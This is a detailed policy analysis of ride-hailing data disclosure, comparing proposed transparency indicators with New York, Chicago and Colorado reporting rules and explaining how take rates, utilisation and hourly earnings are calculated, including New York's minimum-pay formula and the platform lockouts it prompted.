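These intervals help check different complaints. Drivers on Reddit objected to poor pay for long pickups, and the second and third timestamps show how long the drive to the passenger took. The list also has separate lines for waiting pay and stop pay, so a driver who waited four minutes for a late passenger could check whether the platform paid for the wait. Passenger time would show how many drivers have had the same experience as the one who earned about $13 for an hour in traffic. The gap between request and acceptance is harder to interpret, because a long one may mean that several drivers turned the ride down or that no driver was free.

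The choice of interval also affects hourly pay. If the driver in the example earns $15, hourly pay is $25 for the time with the passenger, but only about $18 for the 49 minutes since accepting the ride. A platform could accurately quote the first figure and a driver the second.

The timestamps are useful only if the report defines what triggers them. The driver's wait might start when the phone's GPS comes within some distance of the pickup, or when the driver taps a button. At a large airport, these could be several minutes apart. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues don't specify which to use. In Colorado, the start of dispatch time is similarly unclear. The Colorado General Assembly's law starts it when the driver receives the request, but guidance from the Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics starts it when the driver accepts. The difference is only a few seconds per ride, but the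 24 indicators don't include the time the request arrives, so nobody could use them to calculate dispatch time as the law defines it.

A bigger error arises when drivers accept their next ride before finishing the current one. If the driver in the example accepts another ride at 6:45, the five minutes until 6:50 are passenger time for the first ride and dispatch time for the second. Adding up the two rides counts those minutes twice. This is easy to correct if the records identify the driver, but the 24 indicators don't identify the driver.

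### Two distances and two places

Indicator 9 is the distance covered during the ride. The list omits the distance driven to the pickup, which is odd because drivers pay for that petrol too. Colorado's sampled ride record includes both distances.

Indicator 10 is the distance from the drop-off to the place, such as home, that the driver set in the destination filter. This number is of little use without the distance at the start of the ride, which the record should also include. A ride that ends 28 miles from home brings the driver 32 miles closer if it began 60 miles away, but only 2 miles closer if it began 30 miles away.

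Indicators 11 and 12 are the ZIP codes (US postal areas) of the pickup and drop-off. They suit comparisons between districts but are too coarse for comparing two drivers who leave the same street at the same time. The City of Chicago asks platforms for census blocks and for coordinates to four decimal places, which locate a pickup to within about 11 metres. That is far too precise to publish, but a regulator could use it.

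### Dividing the rider's payment

The remaining twelve indicators are amounts of money:

- 13: what the customer paid;
- 14: the driver's total pay;
- 15 to 20: surge, quest, waiting pay, stop pay, tolls and other promotions;
- 21: the tip;
- 22 to 24: the platform's fee, the part of it that covers insurance, and a breakdown of the rest.

A simple accounting rule shows whether such figures are complete:

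**rider's payment = driver's pay + tip + pass-throughs + taxes and public charges + platform's share**

Suppose the rider in the example pays $34.00. The driver receives $15.00 in pay, a $3.00 tip and $2.50 for a toll. Taxes and public charges come to $3.50. The platform keeps $10.00, of which it spends $4.00 on insurance. These five parts add up to the full $34.00, but the platform's take rate still depends on how it is calculated.

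| Calculation | Take rate |
| --- | --- |
| Platform's $10.00 as a share of the whole $34.00 | 29% |
| Platform's $10.00 as a share of the $25.00 fare (driver's pay plus platform's share) | 40% |
| The $6.00 left after insurance as a share of the $25.00 fare | 24% |

A platform has good reason to quote 24%, because the insurance money goes to somebody else. But the tip, toll and taxes never belonged to the platform, and the two divide only the $25.00, so a driver has good reason to quote 40%.

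Drivers may also arrive at a higher figure than any of these, and Colorado law makes this rather likely. After a ride, the driver's screen must show what the passenger paid before the tip ($31.00 here) and what the driver earned without tips or pass-throughs ($15.00). A driver who subtracts one from the other will conclude that the company kept $16.00, or 52%, but $6.00 of that went on the toll and taxes. The company may add more detail to the screen, and should do so if it wants to avoid this misunderstanding.

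The best main figure for a transparency report is the platform's share of the fare, because its share of the whole payment changes for reasons unrelated to the platform. If the passenger in the example had left no tip, the platform's share of the whole payment would have risen from 29% to 32%. The report should show insurance as a separate amount beside the main figure and, if the company spreads the cost of one policy over many rides, include the formula it uses.

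Averages are another source of disagreement. If a platform keeps $5 of a $10 fare and $5 of a $50 fare, its average take rate per ride is 30%, but it has kept 17% of total fares. Short, cheap rides count for more in the first figure. A report that gives the amounts for each ride lets readers calculate both.

The platform's share can also be negative. If a rider pays $12 and the driver earns $15, the platform covers the other $3. The record should give the platform's share as minus $3, even though Uber describes its fee on such rides as zero. If a company enters zero, the shares won't add up to what the rider paid, and the company's average take rate will look higher than it is.

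### Amounts that an analyst has to guess

The list has no line for taxes and public charges. An analyst could calculate them by subtracting everything else from the customer's payment, but "total driver pay" is ambiguous. It could mean the $15.00 in pay, or the $20.50 that the driver received with the tip and toll. If the platform enters $15.00 and the analyst assumes that it includes the tip and toll, taxes appear to be $9.00. If the platform enters $20.50 and the analyst subtracts the tip and toll again, taxes appear to be minus $2.00, which would alert the analyst to the error. Worse, a company could include the taxes in its own fee. The platform's share would then be $13.50, and its take rate 40% of the whole payment instead of 29%.

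Base pay, meaning pay before extras such as surges and bonuses, has no line either. It too must be calculated by subtraction, so any error in the other figures carries over into it. Drivers need base pay to check a ride against a published rate per mile and minute. Without this line, it is also unclear where to record newer kinds of pay, such as the 5% that Uber adds to most fares for drivers in its higher tiers. One company might call this a promotion, while another might leave it in the total.

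Both problems have a simple remedy. Dalal, one of the researchers behind the list, suggested in comments to Colorado's labour division that delivery companies give drivers a data dictionary with their records. It would define every column and give its data type and possible values. Ride records need a data dictionary too, and a rule on empty cells. The City of Chicago's *TNP Reporting Manual* (2020) requires companies to leave unknown values blank and enter zero only when they know the value is zero. Without such a rule, a zero for waiting pay might mean that the driver received nothing or that the company never recorded it.

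### Who drove, and in what kind of car

The 24 indicators describe rides but not drivers. Without a code for each driver, nobody can add up a driver's rides for the day, see how long the driver waited between rides, or tell whether some drivers regularly earn less than others for similar trips. A random number that stays the same from ride to ride is enough, so the code need not be a name or licence number. Colorado's sampled record allows either a licence number or another unique number.

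A driver code also makes it possible to check one file against another. According to the City of Chicago's *Data Quality* page, companies should test before each filing that every driver in the ride file also appears in the driver file, and every vehicle in the vehicle file. The city also collects a file on log-in sessions, which records when each driver became available for work and stopped, the miles driven with and without a passenger, and whether the driver ended the session. Ride records contain none of this, because a driver who logs in for two hours and gets no rides leaves no ride record. Toronto publishes similar data, with more than 300 million rows. Slee explains in *Toronto and Chicago Ridehail Charts* that each row covers one vehicle in one hour and gives the time spent in each phase of work, the fares and the estimated distance.

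The list also omits the type of service, which the published record could show with one more column. Platforms charge more for a large or luxurious car, and pay for such rides differs accordingly. An analyst who can't identify these rides might mistake the difference for unequal treatment. Dalal proposed that Colorado sort rides by type of service (standard, premium or extra-large), area, time, type of day, and drivers' language and gender before drawing its sample.

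### Recording the offers

Ride records cannot explain who gets which ride, because the offers that drivers declined leave no trace in them.

Since February 2025, ride-hailing companies in Colorado may not punish drivers for declining rides by hampering their access to offers, driver support or area preferences. For example, the state's labour division says a company may no longer reserve priority support for drivers who accept at least 90% of offers, though it may reserve it for drivers who completed 100 rides in three months. The companies' half-yearly filings do not include offers, so the division cannot use them to find out whether drivers who decline rides get fewer or worse offers afterwards. It would have to investigate each company instead.

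An offer record would fill this gap. It should have at least these fields:

| Field | What it is for |
| --- | --- |
| Codes for the offer and the passenger's request | Linking all offers for one request to each other and to the ride |
| Driver code | Following one driver's offers over time |
| Time sent and time answered | Measuring how long the driver had to decide |
| Outcome: accepted, declined, lapsed or withdrawn | Calculating acceptance rates and separating refusals from missed offers |
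| Form: exclusive offer, shared list or automatic acceptance | Separating drivers' choices from the app's settings |
| Driver's zone, and whether the driver was free or finishing a ride | Comparing drivers in the same position |
| Estimated miles and minutes, to the pickup and to the drop-off | Checking the estimates against the ride |
| Pay on the screen, with any surge and advance tip | Finding different pay for the same request |
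| Destination details on the screen | Checking whether some drivers see less than others |
| Type of service | Comparing like with like |
| Driver's acceptance rate, cancellation rate, rating and tier at that moment | Testing whether scores affect later offers |

A ride-hailing company in Colorado could build about half of this record by saving the information the law already requires it to show drivers with every offer, including any tip the passenger has promised in advance.

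Offers that the platform never made are harder to record. A list of actual offers only partly explains why a driver waited 20 minutes on a busy street while the work went to others. The platform would also have to save, for each request, the codes of the drivers whom its software considered and passed over. With 20 such drivers per ride, the file would quickly become enormous. A sample of requests would be more sensible than a full record, because a few thousand well-documented choices should be enough to learn how the software chooses.

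Chicago comes closest to an offer record for ride-hailing, though it doesn't come very close. The City of Chicago's *Trip Request* file has one row for each request by a passenger, with the time, the prices quoted for a private and a shared ride, and one of five outcomes:

1. the ride took place;
2. nobody accepted;
3. the passenger cancelled;
4. the passenger did not turn up;
5. the driver cancelled and no other car came.

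The file records the same outcome whether the first driver accepts a request or a sixth accepts it after five decline. It also omits a driver's cancellation if another driver takes over. Requests that fail because there are no drivers and requests that every driver refuses share an outcome as well. Companies send the file only when the city asks for it. Chicago can also ask for the messages companies use to try to influence where drivers go, but the City of Chicago's *TNP Reporting Manual* excludes messages about ride requests and the responses to them, so those records don't include offers either.

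### The same ride in New York, Chicago and Colorado

New York and Chicago publish a row for every ride, and Colorado's law specifies what companies must report about each ride in the state's sample. The table compares all three with the 24 indicators. The New York column follows the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Data Dictionary* (2025), and the Chicago column follows the City of Chicago's public file for 2018 to 2022, to which the city has since added a few fields.

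| Item | 24 indicators | New York, public | Chicago, public | Colorado, sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time of request | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Time of acceptance | Yes | No | No | No |
| Arrival at pickup | Yes | Wheelchair-accessible cars only | No | No |
| Start and end of ride | Yes | Yes | Yes | Time of day it began, no date |
| Stops | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dispatch time | By subtraction | No | No | Yes |
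| Passenger time | By subtraction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles to pickup | No | No | No | Yes |
| Miles with passenger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distance left to driver's chosen destination | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pickup and drop-off | ZIP code | Taxi zone | Census tract and community area | ZIP code |
| Rider's whole payment | Yes | By addition | Yes | Yes |
| Fare before tips, tolls and taxes | By addition | Yes | Yes | No |
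| Driver's pay | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Surge, waiting and stop pay | Yes | No | No | No |
| Quest bonus | Amount | No | No | Yes or no |
| Tip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tolls | Yes | Yes | Mixed with other charges | With other pass-throughs |
| Taxes and public charges | By subtraction | Five separate lines | Mixed with other charges | No |
| Platform's share | Yes | By subtraction | No | Mixed with taxes |
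| Insurance | Yes | No | No | No |
| Driver code | No | No | No | Yes |
| Shared ride | No | Requested; matched | Requested; number of rides pooled | No |
| Cancellation | No | No | No | Yes, and by whom |

The $34.00 ride would look different in each place. In New York, the fare is $25.00 and the driver's pay, which excludes tolls and tips, is $15.00. That leaves the platform $10.00, or 40% of the fare. The toll and tip have their own columns, as do sales tax, the airport fee, two congestion charges and a levy for the Black Car Fund, which covers drivers injured at work. New York defines the fare as the amount before "tolls, tips, taxes, and fees". It is unclear whether these fees include a booking charge that the company keeps. If they do, the charge appears in no column and the platform's calculated share is too small.

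Chicago's public file gives the same $25.00 fare, the $3.00 tip and $6.00 in additional charges, which combine the toll and taxes. It omits the driver's pay, so nobody can calculate a take rate from it. Companies give the city more detail, reporting the driver's pay, the time of arrival at the pickup, tolls, government taxes and their own fees separately. The city also rounds published times to the nearest 15 minutes and fares to the nearest $2.50, according to the City of Chicago's *Transportation Network Providers* (2025).

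In Colorado's sample, the rider pays $34.00 including the tip, and the driver receives $20.50 including the tip and toll. The remaining $13.50 is the platform's $10.00 plus $3.50 in taxes, but the sample gives no way to separate them. An official who counted the full $13.50 as the platform's share would overstate that share by more than a third. The failed 2026 bill would have added the taxes to the disclosure, and that provision is worth reintroducing whatever happens to the proposed cap on the platform's share.

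New York has the clearest division of the fare, and Colorado has the best account of the driver's work before the passenger gets in. The 24 indicators have the most detail on time and the different kinds of pay. A lawmaker could combine all three, or could start with less and add to it gradually, as New York did. According to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Trip Record User Guide*, in 2015 for-hire companies supplied only the pickup time and place and the base that sent the car. The file for large platforms now has 25 columns.

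### Shared rides

A table with one row per booking can count a driver's time twice when passengers share a car. Suppose one passenger is in the car from 6:00 to 6:30 and a second, who booked separately, from 6:10 to 6:40. Their two records add up to 60 minutes of passenger time, although the driver carried passengers for only 40. A utilisation rate calculated from that total could exceed 100%.

Colorado avoids this by counting from when the first passenger gets in until the last gets out. Chicago has one record for each customer but gives those on the same run a shared-trip code, which covers the whole run from empty car to empty car. Chicago's method is better for a transparency report because it keeps each passenger's payment and still lets an analyst calculate the 40 minutes. However, a company that repeats the driver's pay for the whole run in every passenger's row will appear to have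 paid the driver more than once.

Passengers can be misled in a similar way. In Colorado, platforms must show each passenger on a shared ride what the driver earns for the whole run. If two passengers pay $12 and $14 and the driver earns $16, the first passenger will see that the driver earned $4 more than she paid, and may think that the platform lost money. The two payments total $26, which leaves $10 for the platform and taxes.

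A record also needs to distinguish passengers who agreed to share from those who did. An older New York file had a single column for shared rides. Most companies marked only rides on which they matched the passenger with another, but Lyft also marked rides on which a passenger asked to share and wasn't matched, as the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Data Dictionary Trip Records FHV* warns. Counts of shared rides were therefore not comparable between companies. New York's file for large platforms now has separate columns for requests and matches.

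### Cancelled rides and changed destinations

A driver may spend ten minutes driving to a pickup and another five waiting for a passenger who never appears. New York and Chicago record only rides that took place, so those 15 minutes are missing from their ride files. Under the 24 indicators, the record would presumably stop at the end of the wait, but it wouldn't show whether the passenger failed to appear, the passenger cancelled or the driver gave up. Colorado samples from all rides for which a company sent a driver, so its record includes cancelled rides, the miles and minutes the driver spent on them, and who cancelled.

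It would also help to record the time of a cancellation, any fee the passenger paid, the driver's share of that fee and the reason. The reason matters because a simple count doesn't distinguish cancellations made for safety from those made for convenience. If a second driver then takes the passenger, the report should keep both records and link them with the request code.

A passenger may also change the destination during a ride. In an example from Colorado's labour division, this raises both the price and the driver's pay, and the company may then correct the figures it has already shown the passenger. A ride record with only the final drop-off and final pay would hide the change. The driver may have accepted a short trip towards home and ended up with a long one in the other direction. On shared rides, the trip can also change without any passenger changing plans, because the company may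 add a second passenger after the driver has accepted and need not make a new offer.

The record should keep the original destination beside the final one, with the time of any change and who asked for it. The offer record supplies the original estimates of time and pay, so comparing the two records would also reveal estimates that were wrong from the start. Dalal notes that many delivery drivers find the time estimates too short because they leave out long waits at the pickup. If an offer shows $12 for 20 minutes' work, the driver expects to earn $36 an hour, but if the job takes 30 minutes, the rate is $24. Colorado requires these estimates on every offer but leaves them out of its sample, so the division cannot use the sample to check their accuracy.

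### Bonuses earned over many rides

A quest pays a bonus for a series of rides, so the company has to choose how to record it for each ride. Suppose a driver earns a $100 bonus for 30 rides, and the $34.00 ride is the thirtieth. If the company enters the whole bonus there, the driver earns $115 on a $25 fare and the platform appears to lose $90. If it spreads the bonus evenly, each ride gets $3.33. The platform's share of the $34.00 ride then falls from $10.00 to $6.67, and its take rate from 40% to 27% of the fare. Indicator 16, the quest amount earned, allows either method, so two companies with identical bonuses could report very different figures.

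Colorado doesn't divide bonuses among rides. Its sampled record shows only whether the ride helped the driver complete a quest that led to a bonus, and the amount is included in the driver's total for the half-year. Chicago also keeps bonuses out of the ride file. Companies there report them for each driver and period in a separate compensation file, along with hourly pay and deductions for things such as vehicle payments and petrol. That file combines bonuses with all other extra payments in one column.

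Spreading the bonus evenly across rides gives a fair average but assigns each ride an amount that nobody paid at the time. A separate bonus record is more accurate. It would contain the driver code, the terms, the start and end dates, the progress made and the amount paid, and each ride that counted towards the bonus would be labelled with the bonus's code. Analysts could then calculate take rates with and without bonuses. The record should include quests that drivers failed to complete. A driver who stops after 28 of 30 rides gets no bonus, and under Colorado's rule none of those 28 rides would be marked.

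## Summarising drivers' work: hours, earnings, acceptance rates and ratings

Ride records for a large city contain millions of rows, but a driver deciding whether to rent a car for the work, or a legislator considering a pay floor, needs only a few figures. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues propose 11 driver statistics, numbered 25 to 35 on their list, which platforms would release every month. They word each one as a short question, such as what the average acceptance rate is "for each location". Most of the questions don't specify what to divide by what, how large a location is or how long a period the answer covers, so two companies could answer honestly and still give figures that can't be compared.

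### Defining the 11 indicators

The definitions below are one way to fill those gaps. A driver's main city is the one where they spent the most logged-in time that month.

| No. | Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Place | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | Average hours | All logged-in hours | Driver-days (one driver logging in on one day) | Main city | Day, averaged over the month |
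| 26 | Hourly earnings | Pay and bonuses, without tips or pass-throughs | Logged-in hours | Main city | Month |
| 27 | Utilisation rate | Hours with a paying passenger | Logged-in hours | Main city | Month |
| 28 | Rating by riders | Sum of all stars | Rides that riders rated | Pickup city | Month |
| 29 | Acceptance rate | Offers that drivers accepted | Offers that appeared on drivers' screens | Driver's city at the time | Month |
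| 30 | Cancellation rate | Cancellations after acceptance, with drivers' and riders' shown separately | Rides that drivers accepted | Pickup city | Month |
| 31 | Drivers' feedback on riders | Comments on each theme | All comments by drivers | Pickup city | Month |
| 32 | Riders' feedback on drivers | Comments on each theme | All comments by riders | Pickup city | Month |
| 33 | Age | Drivers in each age group | Drivers of known age who logged in | Main city | Month |
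| 34 | Gender | Drivers of each gender | Drivers of known gender who logged in | Main city | Month |
| 35 | Race | Drivers of each race | Drivers of known race who logged in | Main city | Month |

Hours and earnings are counted under the driver's main city because a driver may earn money in one place and wait in another. For example, a driver may take a passenger from Newark to Manhattan and then wait in Manhattan for the next offer. If the platform assigned pay by pickup location and hours by the car's position, hourly earnings would look too high in Newark and too low in Manhattan.

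The rating covers a single month because an average of the star ratings displayed in Uber's app would respond slowly to any change. Those ratings go back 500 trips, which take almost a year for somebody who drives ten a week. A report that gives feedback as percentages should also give the number of rides. If 10,000 rides produce 100 comments and 30 of them are complaints about unsafe driving, the complaints make up 30% of comments but concern only 0.3% of rides.

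### One driver, four hourly rates

Suppose a driver logs in for 40 hours in a week and spends 18 of them with a passenger, 6 driving to pickups and 16 waiting for offers. The utilisation rate is 45%, and the platform pays $800.

| Calculation | Hourly earnings |
| --- | --- |
| $800 for 18 hours with a passenger | $44.44 |
| $800 for 24 hours of dispatch or passenger time | $33.33 |
| $800 for 40 logged-in hours | $20.00 |
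| $520, after $280 in car costs, for 40 logged-in hours | $13.00 |

The list of indicators includes an "average hourly rate" but doesn't specify which hours to use. A company could therefore truthfully advertise $44 an hour to new drivers who would end the week with $13 for each hour they spent on the job. Logged-in hours are the best choice for the main figure. Platforms may object that if a driver leaves the app on at home for 40 hours and declines every offer, counting those hours overstates the work. That is a fair point, and offer records would help by separating time without offers from time spent declining them. But it doesn't justify leaving out waiting time altogether, since drivers cannot accept rides they are never offered.

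Car costs are harder to report because the platform doesn't know them. For its pay rules, the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission estimated the cost of an ordinary ride-hailing car at 85 cents a mile (*Notice of Promulgation*, 2025). At that rate, $280 covers about 330 miles. But the estimate is an average, and costs range from 75 cents a mile for the owner of a petrol car to $1.13 for someone who rents an electric one. Over 330 miles, the owner would keep $13.79 per logged-in hour and the renter $10.65. A report is therefore more useful if it gives pay before costs and all miles driven, so that readers can apply their own cost per mile.

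### Which average?

If one driver earns $300 in 10 hours and another earns $600 in 40, their hourly rates are $30 and $15, and the mean of the two rates is $22.50. Together they earn $900 in 50 hours, a pooled rate of $18. The mean gives each driver equal weight, while the pooled rate gives each hour equal weight. The mean is higher here because the driver who works fewer hours earns more per hour, so a platform that wanted to look generous would choose it.

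Both averages can also rise when nobody's pay has changed. If a third driver joins and also earns $300 in 10 hours, the mean rises to $25 and the pooled rate to $20. The company could then announce an 11% increase in hourly earnings. Sorting drivers into bands by weekly hours prevents this, because average hourly earnings would stay at $30 in the short-hours band and $15 in the long-hours band.

Within each band, the median is more informative than the mean. If five drivers earn $12, $14, $16, $18 and $60 an hour, the mean is $24, although four of them earn $18 or less. The median, which is the middle driver's rate, is $16. Percentiles describe the rest of the range. For example, a tenth of drivers earn less than the 10th percentile. A legislator considering a floor of $15 needs to know how many drivers earn less than that, which can't be worked out from an average. A good table would have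 a row for each hours band, with the number of drivers, their total hours and pay, and the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of hourly earnings. Readers could still calculate the pooled rate from the totals.

New York's published figures show why the hours matter. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026) reports that drivers' median weekly earnings before expenses ranged from roughly $1,100 to $1,400 between February 2025 and January 2026, but it doesn't give their hours. A driver who earned $1,200 in a week made $30 an hour if they worked 40 hours, but only $20 if they worked 60. In *Testimony of Chair and Commissioner David Do*, Do (2025) told the city council that full-time drivers' median annual earnings before taxes and expenses had risen from $50,000 in 2019 to $63,000. This figure is more useful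 because it covers only full-time drivers, though Do didn't tell the council how many hours count as full-time.

### Drivers with two apps open

A driver can wait for offers from Uber and Lyft at the same time, and each company then counts the wait as its own. Suppose that in one hour a driver carries an Uber passenger for 30 minutes, earning $20, and a Lyft passenger for 15 minutes, earning $10. If the driver never logs out of either app, the records look like this:

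| | Logged-in minutes | Passenger minutes | Utilisation rate | Pay per logged-in hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber's record | 60 | 30 | 50% | $20 |
| Lyft's record | 60 | 15 | 25% | $10 |
| Both records added together | 120 | 45 | 37.5% | $15 |
| What the driver did | 60 | 45 | 75% | $30 |

Neither company can correct this alone, because neither has the other's records. A regulator can match the two sets of records if both companies identify each driver by the same number. Colorado's law doesn't require a shared number, so the state cannot match the records if each company invents its own codes. New York requires companies to report the position and status of every available car at least once a minute, which should be enough to find most of the overlap. A company that publishes its figures alone should at least warn readers that its logged-in hours may include work for a competitor.

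### Offers that nobody answered and rides that drivers cancelled

The acceptance rate depends on how the platform treats offers that lapse. Suppose a driver receives 105 offers, accepts 85, declines 15 and misses 5 while changing lanes. The acceptance rate is 81% if the missed offers count and 85% if they don't. Uber's threshold for seeing trip details in advance has been 85% in New Zealand, so the five missed offers could determine whether the driver sees those details. A platform can record how long an offer stayed on the screen, but not whether the driver looked at it. The report should therefore give separate shares for accepted, declined, lapsed and withdrawn offers. It should also list drivers who have set the app to accept everything separately, since their 100% rate doesn't reflect the quality of the offers.

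A citywide average acceptance rate can also mislead because one unattractive request can produce many refusals. Suppose passengers make 100 requests. For 90 of them, the first driver offered the trip accepts, but for each of the other 10, nine drivers decline before a tenth accepts. Drivers have then accepted 100 of 190 offers, or 53%, although they objected to only a tenth of the requests. Publishing the number of offers per request would correct the impression a reader could otherwise form that drivers in this city are unusually choosy.

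A low cancellation rate isn't necessarily a good sign, because some drivers keep trips that worry them to protect their record. A platform could ask drivers why they cancelled and leave safety cancellations out of their scores, but still count them in the report. Drivers would then be tempted to cite safety for every cancellation, even when they had turned a passenger away because of the passenger's race or guide dog. To discourage this, the platform could publish how often drivers give each reason, and a regulator could compare a sample of cancellations with the passengers' accounts.

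These definitions can affect whether a driver is able to work at all. New York's 2025 rules let companies block drivers without advance notice for "excessive cancellation or non-acceptance of dispatches", but give no number for "excessive". Colorado bans companies from punishing drivers for lawful refusals.

### Ratings and the drivers behind them

Passengers' prejudices can lower a driver's rating without leaving any other trace. If one passenger in ten takes off a star because of a driver's race or accent, the driver's average falls by 0.1. Ratings count towards Uber's tiers, so even a small difference could cost the driver money. It is uncertain how often this happens, and drivers who suspect it cannot check.

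The 11 indicators wouldn't show whether racial prejudice affects drivers' ratings, because they give a city's average rating separately from the racial make-up of its drivers. Low ratings in a city with many Black drivers might reflect passengers' prejudice or just bad traffic. The platform would have to publish average ratings for each racial group of drivers within the same city and for similar rides, much as in a test for unequal pay.

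That is only possible if the platform knows each driver's group. It probably has the driver's date of birth from the licence, but it may never have asked about race. Colorado requires information on gender and language only "when available", and only for drivers affected by a deactivation, so its filings cannot show whether those drivers differ from the rest.

Platforms could ask drivers to volunteer the information, but many may not reply. When New York's regulator surveyed more than 89,000 drivers about their expenses, it received 6,757 responses, and the response rate was 4.8% after it removed outliers. A report should therefore include the number of drivers who didn't answer. If 400 of 1,000 drivers state their gender and 100 of them are women, the published share of women is 25%, but the true share among all 1,000 could be from 10% to 70%.

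### New York's pay formula

All of these figures become harder to trust once money depends on them. New York City has had the longest experience of this with the utilisation rate. Since February 2019 it has set minimum pay for each ride on the largest platforms, now Uber and Lyft, with this formula:

**minimum pay = (miles × rate per mile ÷ utilisation rate) + (minutes × rate per minute ÷ utilisation rate)**

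New York City's formula for drivers' minimum pay counts only the miles and minutes they drive with a passenger. The rate per mile covers the car, fuel, maintenance and insurance, and started at 63.1 cents. The city set the rate per minute to give drivers an average of $17.22 an hour after expenses, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2023). The formula then divides pay for the ride by the utilisation rate, which is the share of logged-in time that drivers across the city have passengers. This is meant to pay drivers for waiting and driving to pickups as well. If the utilisation rate is 50%, a ride that would otherwise pay $20 must pay $40.

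The division also makes idle drivers expensive for the companies, because taking on too many drivers lowers the utilisation rate and raises the cost of every ride. The commission expected the companies to respond mainly by recruiting fewer drivers.

The UCLA Labor Center (2023) points out that the formula sets a minimum for each ride and doesn't guarantee an hourly wage. It uses the same utilisation rate for every driver, so drivers who wait longer than average earn less than intended.

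### How Uber and Lyft raised the rate by locking drivers out

Until 2025, the formula used a utilisation rate of 58% as long as the actual industry-wide rate had been at least 53% in the previous calendar year. If it had been lower, the formula switched to the actual rate the following March. Do explained that the five-point margin was supposed to keep companies from locking drivers out over minor fluctuations. But it also meant that a fall in the actual rate from 53.0% to 52.9% would have raised minimum pay by almost 10%, because the formula would have divided by 52.9% instead of 58%.

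In 2024 the utilisation rate began to fall below 53%. Uber started locking drivers out of its app at random in May, and Lyft soon did the same, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. This worked because it reduced the waiting time counted in the rate. Suppose the city's drivers log in for 100,000 hours a day and carry passengers for 52,000 of them, a utilisation rate of 52%. If the companies block 4,000 hours of waiting, passengers still get 52,000 hours of rides, but the logged-in total falls to 96,000 hours and the rate rises to 54%, even though the blocked drivers may still be waiting in their cars.

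Some drivers reported losing nearly half their income. Lockouts at one company also put pressure on the other, because blocked drivers could switch to the second company's app and lower its utilisation rate.

Do accused the companies of gaming the system after failing to manage supply and demand, and the commission said they had kept recruiting drivers for years. An Uber spokesperson replied in Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance* that Uber had already stopped adding drivers and had kept a waiting list since early 2024. The spokesperson blamed the automatic link between utilisation and pay for perverse incentives. The two sides disagree about who caused the surplus of drivers, but they describe the incentive in much the same way. The rate covered the whole industry, so a company that recruited fewer drivers had to share the benefit with its competitor.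 Lockouts were quicker than reducing recruitment, and companies had already used them in 2019.

### The 2025 rules and what has happened since

In June 2025 the commission voted to change the formula and restrict lockouts.

| | Earlier rules | 2025 rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilisation rate for minutes | 58%, or the actual rate if below 53% | 53.3% |
| Utilisation rate for miles | The same rate as for minutes | 68.5% |
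| Changes to the rates | Automatic, after a yearly calculation | Only through a new rule, with public comment |
| Notice before blocking a driver for the day | None | 72 hours |
| Access after logging in | No guarantee | 16 hours; the period restarts after 8 hours offline |
| Fine for breaking either lockout rule | None | $500 per failure |

The companies may still block drivers without notice for reasons such as misconduct or a missing licence. The commission calculated the new utilisation rates from data for May 2023 to April 2024, the most recent 12 months without lockouts. The rate for miles is higher because waiting drivers often park, which adds minutes but few miles. Colorado's half-yearly filings would provide enough data to calculate only the rate for miles.

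The commission said that minimum pay for a sample ride of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes rose by about 5%, but it was comparing the new minimum with the one for 2024, and pay had already gone up for inflation in March 2025. According to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay Rates*, the new formula cut the minimum per mile from $1.414 to $1.241 in August and raised the minimum per minute from $0.605 to $0.659. This raised the minimum for the sample ride from $28.76 to $29.08, or about 1%. Slower rides gained more, while the minimum fell for rides that averaged more than about 19 miles an hour.

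Since 1 March 2026, minimum driver pay has been $1.283 a mile and $0.681 a minute, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Minimum High-Volume For-Hire Driver Pay Rates to Increase 3.36%* (2026). The sample ride now pays at least $30.05. At the standard utilisation rate of 53.3%, the per-minute rate alone pays about $21.80 per logged-in hour. A driver with a passenger 45% of the time, as in the earlier example, would get about $18.40 an hour from the per-minute rate.

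Uber told Transport Topics that it expected no more lockouts, but Lyft warned that they would remain possible as long as utilisation played any part in pay (*Uber, Lyft Drivers May See Higher Wages Under NYC Plan*, Transport Topics). Lyft's concern is reasonable, because the commission may use current data when it next revises the rates, and companies could try to influence those data. But any reward for lockouts is now distant and uncertain. The drawback of fixed rates is that recruiting too many drivers no longer automatically raises the companies' costs. New York limits this problem by issuing almost no new vehicle licences except for wheelchair-accessible cars.

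The future of the 72-hour notice is unclear. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Regulatory Agenda* for the year to June 2027 lists it for removal because Local Law 52 of 2026, a city law on deactivation, has different notice requirements. That law was due to take effect on 28 July 2026. Uber and Lyft sued to stop it, as BNN Bloomberg's *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026) reported, and a district court blocked it. Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* reports that unions have asked a federal appeals court to lift the block.

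The commission also plans to make the companies submit data more often so that it can act on violations sooner. Its board has vacancies, however. On 19 November 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani nominated three new members, who need the city council's approval (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Nominates Three Worker Advocates to Fight for Taxi Drivers*, 2026).

Under one of the 2025 changes, companies in New York must record when and why they prevent a driver from becoming available. One permitted reason is "supply management". Any platform that publishes a utilisation rate, in New York or elsewhere, should also publish how many drivers it blocked for this reason and for how many hours. In the example above, readers would then see 4,000 blocked hours next to the improved rate of 54%.

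## Describing the algorithms: inputs, outputs, incentives and changes

A driver can learn from published figures that drivers in the city accept 81% of offers and still not know whether declining a ride leads to worse offers, because that depends on how the platform's software uses the acceptance rate. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues use indicators 36 to 44 to describe the software, but some of these nine are much more useful than others.

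| No. | Indicator | Value to a driver | Value to a regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | Models used for each part of the service | Some: shows which decisions software makes | High: an index for further questions |
| 37 | Input data for each model | High: shows whether the acceptance rate counts | High: may reveal unlawful inputs |
| 38 | Sources of the training data | Low for daily work | High: shows whose data the platform used |
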